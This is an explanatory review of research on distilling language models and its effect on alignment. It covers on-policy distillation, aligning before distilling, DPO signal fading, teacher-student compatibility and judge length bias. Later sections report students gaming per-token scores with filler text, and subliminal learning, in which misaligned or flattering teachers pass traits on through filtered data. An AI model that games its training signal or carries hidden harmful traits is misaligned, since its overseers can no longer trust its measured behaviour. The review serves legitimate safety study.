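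The teacher did not correct the loops because it scored each token given the student's text so far. When a phrase has already appeared many times, a language model assigns a high probability to another repetition. Sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When Yu and colleagues had the teacher continue from the student's loops, it kept repeating the phrase in 93% of cases. The two models' predictions for this worthless text were almost identical, so the loss did almost nothing to discourage the loops.

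This differs from the result of Tiapkin and colleagues, whose students improved steadily when trained on their own text. Answer length may explain the difference. Their summaries and translated sentences were short, while the answers in the mathematics experiment averaged more than 22,000 tokens, so loops had far more opportunity to occur.

The loops also made the teacher seem less useful than it was. With standard on-policy distillation, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved an average of 6.87% of the problems over eight attempts. It solved 14.58% when Yu and colleagues trained it only on the 20% of positions where student and teacher disagreed most. It reached about 20% with their full method, which limits the influence of the most extreme disagreements and directly raises the probability of tokens that the teacher favours but the student rarely writes. The teacher was the same throughout, so the low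 score with standard distillation was due to the method.

### Aligning before or after distillation

Distillation can limit a student's alignment before preference training begins, by removing behaviours that the training would later need. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) compared two orders of training. Developers often distil a large model into a small one and then align the small one, which is cheaper. They can instead align the large model first and then distil it. Only the second order uses an aligned teacher, so the comparison gives some idea of what a developer loses without one.

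Their first experiment replaces text with points on a plane. The true distribution consists of eight round Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters arranged in a square, and each cluster stands for a kind of behaviour. The larger model has room for six clusters and the distilled model for four or three. Preference training then rewards one of the eight original clusters, the target. A point at its centre gets a reward of 10, and a point 1.5 units away gets about 0.1.

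In an illustration from *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025), distillation made the model narrower without making its typical output worse. Precision is measured as the average log probability of the model's samples under the true distribution, and recall as the average log probability of true samples under the model, so higher is better for both. Precision hardly changed (−2.272 before distillation and −2.270 after), while recall fell from −2.01 to −2.96, meaning the distilled model gave true samples about 2.6 times less probability on average. Cha and Cho found this trade-off in both clusters and language models, and they describe it as an advantage when the quality of the output matters more than its variety.

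Cha and Cho produced the distilled model by sharpening the larger model's distribution, which they did by raising each cluster's weight to a power and rescaling. The power is 10 in the caption to the illustration but 1.25 in the appendix. If one cluster has three times the weight of another, a power of 1.25 raises the ratio to about four, while a power of 10 raises it to 59,049. The larger power would practically guarantee that rare clusters disappear, whereas with the smaller one, most of the loss would come from the small model's limited number of clusters.

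Cha and Cho ran each setting 20 times with different random starting points. They used DPO and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In nearly all settings, the models aligned before distillation earned more reward than the models distilled first, and their samples were closer to the target. With most methods, their results also varied less from run to run. Longer training did not make up for distilling first. With a strong penalty for leaving the reference model, the models distilled first sometimes covered more of the true distribution, but they did this by spreading their samples indiscriminately, and they missed the target.

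When alignment comes first, the reference model has broader coverage and the model in training has room for more clusters, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Training the small model against the larger reference model would separate them. Without that experiment, the results are stronger evidence for aligning first than for the explanation of why it helps.

### The same comparison with language models

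Cha and Cho then repeated the comparison with the SmolLM2 family. They treated the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and used its text to train a 360-million-parameter model, which served as the larger model with broad coverage. They distilled the 360-million-parameter model into a 135-million-parameter student using slightly sharpened samples. All the text began with the single prompt "The".

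The target came from a separate 135-million-parameter model, which Cha and Cho trained on strongly sharpened samples from the 360-million-parameter model. They then rewarded text to which the smaller model assigned high probability. They penalized text with very high rewards so that the models would not repeat the same few sentences, and they stopped training before the output lost its variety.

Across three runs, aligning before distilling again did better than distilling first. With PPO, the final small model had higher reward, target precision and recall. With DPO, it had higher reward and target precision but slightly lower recall. In the PPO experiment, the 360-million-parameter model had overtaken the distilled-first model before its own distillation.

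These results are weaker evidence about rare behaviours than they appear, because sharpening concentrates a model on text that was already common. The target therefore consisted of common text, not text that distillation had removed. Distilling the student with slightly sharpened samples should, if anything, have moved it towards the target. The simplest explanation for the advantage may be that a model with 360 million parameters learns a preference better than one with 135 million, and that distillation preserves much of the gain. That would still be a good reason to align the larger model first, but the student's size, rather than lost behaviours, would limit its gains.

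The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* replaces "rare yet desirable behaviors" with "specific target capabilities that were pruned during distillation", but the main claim is the same. The new wording fits the cluster experiment, in which distillation can remove a target completely, but it fits the target in the language experiment no better than the old wording did.

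### Why lost behaviours are hard to recover

If a model almost never produces a behaviour, a reward for that behaviour has little effect, a problem Cha and Cho call the sampling trap. In the DPO experiment with SmolLM2, the model wrote 128 texts in each of 2,000 rounds, or 256,000 in all. A behaviour with a fixed probability of 1 in 100 would appear about 2,560 times. If distillation had reduced the probability to 1 in 100,000, the behaviour would appear two or three times.

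They also describe a learning trap, in which the penalty for diverging from the reference model suppresses the behaviour even after the model has found it. For PPO, they argue that this penalty grows without limit as the reference model's probability for the behaviour approaches zero. This holds in the limit, but a real language model's probabilities do not reach zero, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference's. The penalty is also zero at the start, when the two models are identical.

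The earlier formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty shows how large the effect could be. In the SmolLM2 experiment, the highest available reward is about 8.46 and the penalty weight β is 0.7. Suppose that the rewarded behaviour receives this reward and all other answers receive zero. If the reference model produces the behaviour with a probability of one in a hundred, the ideal trained model produces it more than 99.9% of the time. If the reference probability is one in a million, this falls to about 15%. With β at 0.1, it is practically 100% in both cases. The penalty can therefore limit a rare behaviour, but a developer can weaken the penalty by lowering β, at the risk of letting the model drift in other ways.

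Lowering β does not fix the sampling trap; that requires examples from outside the model, such as answers from people or a larger model. DPO can learn from such examples because it does not require the student to have written either answer in a pair. Cha and Cho tested DPO on a fixed set of pairs, but they generated those pairs with the reference model, so the lost behaviours were just as rare in them.

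### Does DPO ignore rare good answers?

Cha and Cho make a stronger claim about DPO. They argue that it gives almost no training signal for a pair in which the reference model considers the good answer very unlikely. The strength of the signal from one pair depends on a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$w=\sigma(-m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_S(y^+\mid x)}{p_S(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

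The two models are identical when DPO begins, so the two logarithms cancel. As Cai and colleagues note, every pair therefore begins with a margin *m* of zero and a weight *w* of one half, whether the good answer *y*⁺ is rare or common. Cha and Cho instead assume that the first logarithm is close to zero. Under that assumption, if *y*⁺ is very rare under the reference model, subtracting the second logarithm, a large negative number, makes *m* large and *w* almost zero.

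The signal can fade later. Suppose the reference model gives the good answer a probability of one in a million and the bad answer one in a hundred. Training must raise the good answer's probability relative to the bad answer's 10,000-fold before the two are equally likely. The table shows the weight that remains at that point.

| β | Weight at the start | Weight when both answers are equally likely |
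|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

The weight fades mildly at a β of 0.05, which Gao and colleagues used for their teachers, but severely at 0.7, the value in the SmolLM2 experiment. At 0.7, the weight falls to 0.1 once the good answer has gained about 23-fold on the bad one, when the good answer is still more than 400 times less likely. So DPO can stall before it reverses a strong preference in the reference model, but this depends on β and happens during training, not at the beginning.

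*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fading and calls it premature satisfaction. In its example, β is 1 and the bad answer starts about 20 times as likely as the good one. By the time training has reduced that ratio to about 2.7, the weight has dropped to 0.119, although the model still ranks the bad answer higher.

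Yuan and colleagues tested reference models based on Llama-3-8B on a widely used preference dataset. Even the best model, which had already gone through preference training, gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45% of pairs. Length may explain some of these cases, since a longer answer usually has a lower total probability whatever its quality.

Their remedy sets the second logarithm in the formula to zero whenever the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, which treats the model as neutral on that pair. With β at 1, the weight for the rare answer in the table would then start close to 1 and would still be 0.5 when the two answers became equally likely. On two benchmarks of chat quality, this gave an average relative improvement of 41.2% over ordinary DPO. A student may therefore gain little from DPO because of the reference model and the choice of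 β, even when the preference pairs are good.

### From an artificial truth to human preferences

An oracle makes the truth measurable, but a student's distance from the oracle is not the same as its misalignment. Suppose the oracle uses two harmless synonyms equally often, while the student uses them 70% and 30% of the time. The KL divergence from oracle to student is about 0.087. If the oracle also never gives a certain kind of dangerous answer, while the student gives one in every thousand replies, that adds only about 0.001. The reverse divergence would penalise the dangerous answer heavily, but it also depends only on probabilities, not on how much harm an answer does. A student could therefore move closer to the oracle on average and still become more dangerous, or move away from it in harmless ways.

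People also disagree with each other and change their minds, whereas the oracles in these experiments give perfectly consistent judgements. Cha and Cho list this as a limit of their work, along with using a single prompt and small models. They suggest testing models of around 70 billion parameters, where the effects of distillation and alignment may differ. Tiapkin and colleagues' largest student had 250 million parameters, half as many as the smallest model in Gao and colleagues' DPO comparison.

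The teachers' flaws in these experiments were also fairly harmless. Tiapkin and colleagues' teachers fell short of the oracle because they were smaller and had seen a limited number of its answers, which probably produced many small and varied errors. None had learned to flatter users or help with dangerous requests. New answers and varied prompts stopped the students from fitting accidental details of a fixed dataset, but a consistent harmful habit would appear in the new answers too. Researchers have to deliberately give a teacher such a habit to find out whether its student picks it up.

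## Comparisons of better and worse teachers

Researchers can learn how much a teacher matters by training the same student with a better teacher and a worse one, without building a harmful teacher. Gao and colleagues came closest to doing this for preference training. They trained Danube3-500M and Danube2-1.8B to learn from Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B from LLaMA-3.1-8B, and LLaMA-2-7B from LLaMA-2-13B. Every model first learned to follow instructions from the same 10,000 examples. They then trained the teachers with DPO on one of two sets of preference pairs, DPO-MIX-7K or HelpSteer2, and the students learned from the teachers on the same set. They used a reward model to pick each student's best checkpoint and GPT-4 to judge the final answers.

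Gao and colleagues tested two methods of their own. Dual-constrained distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on both the preferred and the rejected answers, and adds a fine-tuning term for the preferred ones. Advantage-guided distillation trains the student on the teacher's advantage. The combined version runs dual-constrained distillation first, then advantage-guided distillation. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA-3.2-1B on DPO-MIX-7K. The win rates compare each model with the student trained with advantage-guided distillation, so that student scores 50%.

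| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 3.29 | 25.1% |
| Fine-tuning without a teacher | 3.34 | 35.7% |
| DPO without a teacher | 3.40 | 33.2% |
| Ordinary distillation | 3.40 | 34.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 3.74 | 29.7% |
| Dual-constrained distillation | 3.50 | 37.5% |
| Advantage-guided distillation | 3.88 | 50.0% |
| Combined method | 4.02 | 53.8% |
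| The teacher itself | 6.26 | 81.7% |

The combined method produced the student with the highest MT-Bench score in all eight pairings of student and dataset.

### Swapping in a less aligned teacher

Gao and colleagues repeated dual-constrained distillation for three of the students, using the teacher they had fine-tuned only on the preferred answers. This teacher had not been trained to avoid bad answers. The next table uses win rates to compare its students with those of the DPO-trained teacher.

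| Student | MT-Bench before | With DPO-trained teacher | With fine-tuned teacher | Win rate with fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.54 | 2.67 | 2.46 | 48.2% |
| Danube2-1.8B | 3.80 | 4.09 | 3.63 | 35.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.26 | 4.96 | 4.60 | 39.1% |

With the less aligned teacher, the students' alignment gains over their starting scores fell from 0.13 to −0.08, from 0.29 to −0.17, and from 0.70 to 0.34. All three students also scored lower than students that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on the same dataset without a teacher (2.49, 3.97 and 4.70). One possible reason is that dual-constrained distillation also trains the student on the rejected answers. A teacher that has never learned to avoid such answers may just train the student to continue them fluently.

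The smallest student's results are the least certain. With 805 comparisons, chance can easily move a win rate by two points, so its 48.2% is consistent with no difference. The other two win rates are much more than two points from 50%.

A second experiment kept the DPO-trained teacher but removed the untuned one from advantage-guided distillation. The training signal then no longer isolated what preference training had changed, so the student learned to favour any output to which the tuned teacher gave high probability. MT-Bench scores fell from 2.56 to 2.43, from 4.12 to 3.78 and from 4.53 to 4.45, and win rates fell from 50% to 31.6%, 36.6% and 46.2%. The teacher was as well aligned as before, so these losses come from the change to the method. They also indicate what a developer might lose if a company releases only the finished version of a model.

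The choice of training answers mattered just as much. In the standard version, Danube2-1.8B learned from the two teachers' evaluations of its own answers. When other answers were used instead, its win rate against the standard version was 30.5% with answers written by the teacher, 30.6% with the dataset's preferred answers, and 49.1% with the dataset's rejected answers. Gao and colleagues explain that a student learns best from the kind of text it will produce in use. That explanation fits the result for the rejected answers only if they resemble the student's own writing, which is plausible for a small model.

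### How much of the gap students close

When a student remains far below its teacher, something other than the teacher's level is probably limiting its gains. The table shows the share of the MT-Bench gap between student and teacher that the combined method closed using DPO-MIX-7K, calculated as the student's gain divided by the teacher's initial lead.

| Student | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
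|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.54 | 2.75 | 5.64 | 7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3.29 | 4.02 | 6.26 | 25% |
| Danube2-1.8B | 3.80 | 4.40 | 5.64 | 33% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.26 | 5.08 | 5.65 | 59% |

On HelpSteer2, the shares were 7%, 23%, 30% and 51%. The two Danube students had the same teacher, data and method, yet one closed more than four times as much of the gap as the other. The difference must come from the students, though it could reflect their earlier training as well as their size. Dual-constrained distillation also left room for improvement, since LLaMA-3.2-1B reached only 3.50 with it and 4.02 with the combined method. A better teacher might have done little for any of the three smaller students.

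A worse teacher still harmed its students, even though it probably scored well above them. Mistral-7B scored about 5.30 before DPO, and the version fine-tuned on preferred answers probably scored close to that. Yet Danube2-1.8B dropped from 4.09 to 3.63 when it learned from the fine-tuned version. A ceiling near 5.30 cannot explain a drop that began at 4.09, so the teacher must have pushed the student in a worse direction.

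Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, test the student's capacity more directly. They pruned either 20% or 50% of the parameters from Vicuna-7B, a chat model. The intact model then taught both pruned copies through a version of DPO that marks the teacher's answers as preferred and adds a second penalty for moving away from the teacher's probabilities. On AlpacaEval, the lightly pruned student closed 70% of the gap and the heavily pruned one closed 19%. On MT-Bench, they closed 46% and 30%, respectively. Pruning damages what a model has learned as well as its capacity to learn, but both students had the same teacher, model family and data.

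### Changing the teacher

The students of Gu and colleagues came much closer to their teachers. In their method, preference-aligned distillation (PAD), the student writes four answers to each prompt. The teacher scores each answer by combining the answer's average log probability per token with the probability that the teacher picks it in a multiple-choice question. These scores determine the ranking probabilities that the student learns to match. On Arena-Hard, Gemma-2-2B rose from 37.55% to 60.00%, closing 95% of the gap to its nine-billion-parameter teacher. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 31.70% to 46.73%, closing 72% of the gap to Llama-3.1-8B.

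Gu and colleagues then gave Llama-3.2-3B a different teacher, Gemma-2-9B. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where the student started at 27.82%. SimPO and PRO are two other ways of training on preferences.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B as teacher | Gemma-2-9B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31.42% | 49.42% |
| SimPO | 32.74% | 49.78% |
| PRO | 32.11% | 50.18% |
| PAD | 33.61% | 51.96% |
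| The teacher itself | 37.01% | 55.27% |

Changing the teacher added 17 or 18 points with every method, while the best method beat the worst by less than three. Llama-3.2-3B could evidently reach about 52%, but it reached only about 34% when it learned from the weaker teacher. This is the clearest case here of a teacher limiting an aligned student's gains.

The judge was Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of the weaker teacher. If it gave higher scores to students of its own family, as the work on preference leakage would predict, the Gemma teacher's true advantage would be larger than measured. However, the same judge also rated Gemma's answers much higher than the other teacher's. A student whose answers resembled Gemma's would therefore score well with this judge, whether or not people liked those answers. The teachers also differ in many ways besides their scores, so the experiment doesn't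 show which of Gemma's qualities helped.

Qwen2.5-1.5B gained less than Llama-3.2-3B from the good teacher, Gemma-2-9B. Its win rate rose from 9.37% to 20.57%, closing 24% of the gap, compared with 88% for Llama-3.2-3B.

### Stronger teachers that teach less

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five base models on answers from twenty models. Larger and stronger models did not always produce better students, although developers had long assumed that the strongest available model makes the best teacher. The paper calls this result the Larger Models' Paradox. Existing measures of answer quality could not precisely predict which teacher would work best, because they do not account for how well a teacher suits a particular student.

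Later tests found a similar pattern in preference training. Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-0.5B with models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the 7B teacher produced the best student. They suggest that the smallest teacher's answers were too often no better than the student's, which put errors into the preference pairs. The largest teacher scored only slightly higher than the 7B one on AlpacaEval (95.46% against 93.08%), and its probabilities were probably further from the student's. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because the student gained only 7.3 points even with the 7B teacher, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7.

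Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, report a more striking reversal on mathematics problems. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had been trained only to predict text. The two strongest teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B after extra reinforcement learning on mathematics. On average across seven benchmarks, the larger teacher solved 65.4% of problems and its student 26.7%, while the smaller teacher solved 50.2% and its student 28.1%.

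The size of this reversal is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report that the larger teacher's student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, in a run that limited extreme token scores, but their final results for the same combination give 13.5%. Both students did better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone (22.4%), so the larger teacher helped, but less than its scores would suggest.

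A student with better preparation made slightly more use of the stronger teacher. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been through instruction training. These are averages over four sets of competition problems:

| | Smaller teacher (1.7B) | Larger teacher (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Student after | 33.4% | 34.4% |
| Teacher | 33.4% | 54.0% |

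The first student matched its teacher, which had the same number of parameters. The second had a teacher more than 20 points better and ended up one point higher. The teacher's level may have limited the first student's gains, but it almost certainly didn't limit the second's.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues may explain why. They let each model attempt a problem up to 1,024 times. The distilled students did better than the base model with few attempts, but the base model caught up when given many. They think on-policy distillation mostly helps a student find solutions it could already produce. If so, a better teacher can make those solutions more frequent but can't add ones the student would never write.

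Compatibility also depends on how a teacher was trained. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two four-billion-parameter teachers that had roughly similar scores. One was the standard chat version. The other was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, so its training was closer to the student's. At the start of distillation, this second teacher's most probable next tokens overlapped more with the student's, and the student it taught did consistently better. The overlap became similar for both teachers later in training, but the difference in performance remained.

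Li and colleagues' most important result for alignment comes from using a model's predecessor as its teacher. JustRL-1.5B gained its mathematical skill through reinforcement learning on top of R1-Distill-1.5B. When they distilled R1-Distill-1.5B into it, JustRL-1.5B lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. They then used a seven-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, and JustRL-1.5B fell to about the same level as with the first teacher, even though the larger teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B had.

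A higher-scoring teacher can therefore erase what a student has learned if the teacher did not have the same kind of training. The effects of preference training might be just as easy to erase. A small model that already refuses dangerous requests could stop refusing them after learning mathematics from a larger model that does not refuse, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

### How a good teacher gives a poor signal

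On-policy distillation uses the teacher to score the student's text, but a model that solves problems well may still be poor at telling a student's good attempts from its bad ones. Wang and colleagues measure this ability with a quantity they call informativeness. In the notation used earlier, for an answer *ŷ* written by the student,

$$I=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\ell\mid\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\ell\mid\text{wrong}\big],\qquad \bar\ell=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}\log\frac{p_T(\hat y_t\mid s_t)}{p_S(\hat y_t\mid s_t)}$$

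The average log ratio $\bar\ell$ is high when the teacher assigns the text a higher probability than the student does. If it averages −0.5 on correct answers and −0.3 on wrong ones, *I* is the difference, −0.2, and training discourages the correct answers more strongly. For the base student, *I* stayed negative with the strongest teacher. With the smaller of the two reinforcement-trained teachers, *I* started negative and then rose above zero, and the student's accuracy improved late in training. A teacher that strongly favors one way of solving problems may assign a lower probability to a clumsy but correct solution than to a neat but wrong one.

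Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, looked for the same problem across several subjects. They had students write 16 answers to each prompt and measured how often the teacher's signal favoured a wrong answer over a correct one. Choosing at random would give 50%. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the rate was 36.3% on moderately hard mathematics and 59.7% on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. With Qwen3-32B, a teacher four times the size, the first rate fell only to 34.7% and the second rose to 65.6%. Zhan and colleagues add up the log ratios over the whole answer instead of averaging them, so some of these mistakes may reflect the lengths of the answers.

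Li and colleagues propose a different cause. They found that even teachers that failed to improve a student gave higher scores to correct answers overall. In their account, the signal is informative across whole answers but nearly flat around the student's current behaviour, so small changes to the student's probabilities earn almost no reward. Other teachers could still fail by giving a reversed signal, which makes the student worse, whereas a flat signal only wastes training. Li and colleagues fixed some failing runs by first fine-tuning the student on answers written by the teacher, which brought the two models' probabilities closer together.

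Zhan and colleagues showed that teachers that perform about equally well can produce very different students. They gave Gemma-3-12B further reinforcement learning in two ways. Both rewarded good answers, but one also moved the teacher's probabilities towards those of a small model, and the other moved them away. The resulting teachers were almost equally good at mathematics and tied on a test of instruction-following scored by a reward model.

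| | Mathematics | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible teacher | 0.656 | 0.961 |
| Incompatible teacher | 0.649 | 0.961 |
| Student before | 0.413 | 0.673 |
| Student of compatible teacher | 0.523 | 0.713 |
| Student of incompatible teacher | 0.165 | 0.252 |

A developer who tested only the teachers' answers would have had no warning. Measuring how often each teacher's signal favoured wrong answers would have given one, since the rate on this mathematics test was 18.4% for the compatible teacher and 38.5% for the incompatible one. Calculating this rate requires knowing which answers are correct, which is difficult in open-ended conversation.

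Some of the poor signal is noise. Zhan and colleagues found that common tokens such as "the" contribute heavily to the KL divergence even where neither model is likely to use them. A language model gives common words a little probability everywhere, so part of the student's training goes into matching these small, irrelevant amounts. This may be one reason removing the untuned teacher hurt Gao and colleagues' students. The tuned and untuned versions of a teacher probably share most of this noise, so comparing them cancels much of it.

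Gu and colleagues found another weakness in using probability as a measure of quality. The student's length-controlled win rate rose by 2.1 points when their Gemma teacher ranked answers only by average log probability, and by 10.1 points when the ranking also used the teacher's multiple-choice judgments. The teacher had useful preferences that were poorly reflected in the probabilities it assigned to the text.

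Sometimes the student raises its score without improving its answers. The version of on-policy distillation that Wang and colleagues studied trains on the average score per token. Suppose a wrong answer has 100 tokens and an average score of −0.5. If the student adds 900 tokens of filler that score zero, the average improves to −0.05, and the pressure to change almost disappears. The student can also write an opening that the teacher scores highly, such as a restatement of the problem, and then stop. Wang and colleagues saw both patterns, with scores rising while accuracy fell. Capping extreme token scores raised the larger teacher's student from 26.7% to 28.1% without changing the teacher.

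### When the teacher and the judge share a bias

Preference training usually has no correct answers to check against, and the teacher and the judge may favor the same superficial features. Suppose training makes a student's answers 0.2 points worse on a ten-point scale but much longer. If the judge adds half a point for length, the measured score rises by 0.3. A teacher that also favors length will look like a good teacher because it taught the student to exploit the judge.

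These experiments give more evidence of length bias than of any other bias. On AlpacaEval, Gu and colleagues' Gemma student had a raw win rate of 59.50%, and its teacher had 42.50%. After the correction for length, the teacher led with 55.27% to the student's 49.62%, so much of the student's apparent lead came from longer answers. The student probably didn't learn to write longer answers from the teacher's own writing, since the correction raised the teacher's score. The teacher may prefer longer answers when it judges them, but Gu and colleagues did not test that. Length did not inflate the gain of their Llama student, which was 3.5 points before the correction and 5.8 after it.

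The effect casts doubt on other cases where students seem to outperform their teachers. On prompts similar to those used in training, GPT-4o preferred the answers of Zhang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter student to those of its 7B teacher, and the student's win rate was 14 percentage points higher than its loss rate. On MT-Bench, however, the student scored 6.10 and the teacher 7.42. Gao and colleagues' LLaMA-2-7B student had a higher win rate than its teacher on AlpacaEval (59.6% to 42.6%) but a lower score on MT-Bench (5.08 to 5.65). Neither win-rate comparison corrects for length. These students may really be better at some kinds of request, or their answers may have more of some feature that judges like.

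Gao and colleagues also ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on six tests with fixed answers, which don't need a judge. The combined method raised its average from 42.00 to 43.03, closing only 5% of the gap to the teacher, but most of these tests measure knowledge or reasoning, which preference training isn't designed to improve. The teacher also added little on the most relevant test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The student's score rose from 40.91 to 45.89 with the combined method and to 45.17 with DPO alone.

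Gu and colleagues assigned the answers to the multiple-choice letters at random, so a preference for one letter should average out. Flattery is harder to control because it is part of the answer itself, and none of the benchmarks in these comparisons scores it separately. If a student learned to flatter from its teacher's rankings, a judge that penalized flattery would lower its score, but a judge that favored flattery, as the teacher did, would record an alignment gain.

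## Tests of whether a teacher's harmful traits reach the student

A student can get a good chat score and still have a harmful trait, so researchers look for such traits directly. They choose a teacher with a known trait, remove anything that shows the trait from the teacher's output, train a student on what remains, and test the student for the trait.

### Subliminal learning

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) by Cloud, Le and colleagues, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed a GPT-4.1 model to love owls and asked it to write number sequences. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, which had no instruction about owls, on the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite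 animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Students also picked up the preference when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

The researchers also tested misaligned teachers, which they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Scientific American reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from these teachers' number sequences. The students still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, about 10% of the time according to BestHub's *How Subconscious Learning in Large Language Models Can Transfer Behavioral Biases*. Training on these teachers' worked solutions to mathematics problems had a similar effect. Brodsky reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that students trained on similar solutions from aligned teachers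 did not become misaligned, so training on worked solutions did not by itself cause the misalignment.

In tests of subliminal learning, numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no effect on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. Most students in the comparisons of better and worse teachers differed from their teachers in family or size, so subliminal learning probably played little part in their results. The pruned Vicuna students are an exception because each began as a damaged copy of its teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that developers often start a student from parameters derived from the teacher because this improves distillation. This could also help the teacher's traits pass to the student.

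### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also prove that some transfer must happen under idealised conditions. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out the core of the argument. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ<sub>T</sub>. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output on the student's training prompts changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. A student that takes one step to reduce the squared difference changes its own parameters by

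$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

where η is the step size. The product Δ<sub>T</sub>·Δ<sub>S</sub> is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. It is zero only if the teacher's training made no difference to its outputs on these prompts. If the teacher also learned its trait in one small step, the student's step cannot make the student worse at the trait, and usually makes it slightly better.

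For example, a model might have only two parameters, *a* and *b*, where a higher *b* makes it flatter people more and its output on number prompts is *a* + *b*/2. Training the teacher to flatter raises its *b* by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.05. When the student is trained only on those numbers, the gradient step that closes the gap raises its *a* by 0.04 and its *b* by 0.02. The student therefore acquires a fifth of the teacher's increase in flattery, even though the data contain no flattery. A student built differently, with a number output of *a* − *b*/2, would raise *a* by 0.04 and lower *b* by 0.02 to get the same 0.05 increase, and so would become less flattering.

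The theorem covers only the first training step and does not give the size of the effect. Real training takes thousands of steps, during which the student moves away from the shared starting point. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, a bigger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can reduce the share of that change the student recovers over many steps.

Kitkana and Arora tested what happens after the first training step, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned from real images. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs, yet it recognised 55.28% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The student's training gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition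 on about 78% of steps, although the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10.14%, though it matched the teacher's spare outputs as well as before. They also penalised the student early in training for moving away from its starting point, which slowed the transfer, but its accuracy still reached 48.97%.

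### How precisely a trait passes

A student that moves towards its teacher may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probability of 30 possible answers. A teacher told to love emerald raised its student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than that of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. This is still well below the rate of about 97% expected by chance with 30 candidates.

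The student may also pick up the subject of a teacher's preference without picking up whether the teacher loves or hates it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. In other cases, the student did pick up the teacher's attitude. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. A test only for the teacher's exact behaviour could therefore miss a related change in the student.

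*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes side effects of this kind in a Qwen model. The model normally declined to name a favourite politician about 20–25% of the time, but it refused less often after learning from a teacher that had a favourite. Training on data from an animal-loving teacher also cut the Qwen model's share of valid answers to questions about animals from about 99% to about 50%. Ministral, another open model, hardly changed.

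### Competing explanations

The theorem explains why the student moves towards the teacher, but it doesn't explain why numbers generated by a language model transmit some traits and not others. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

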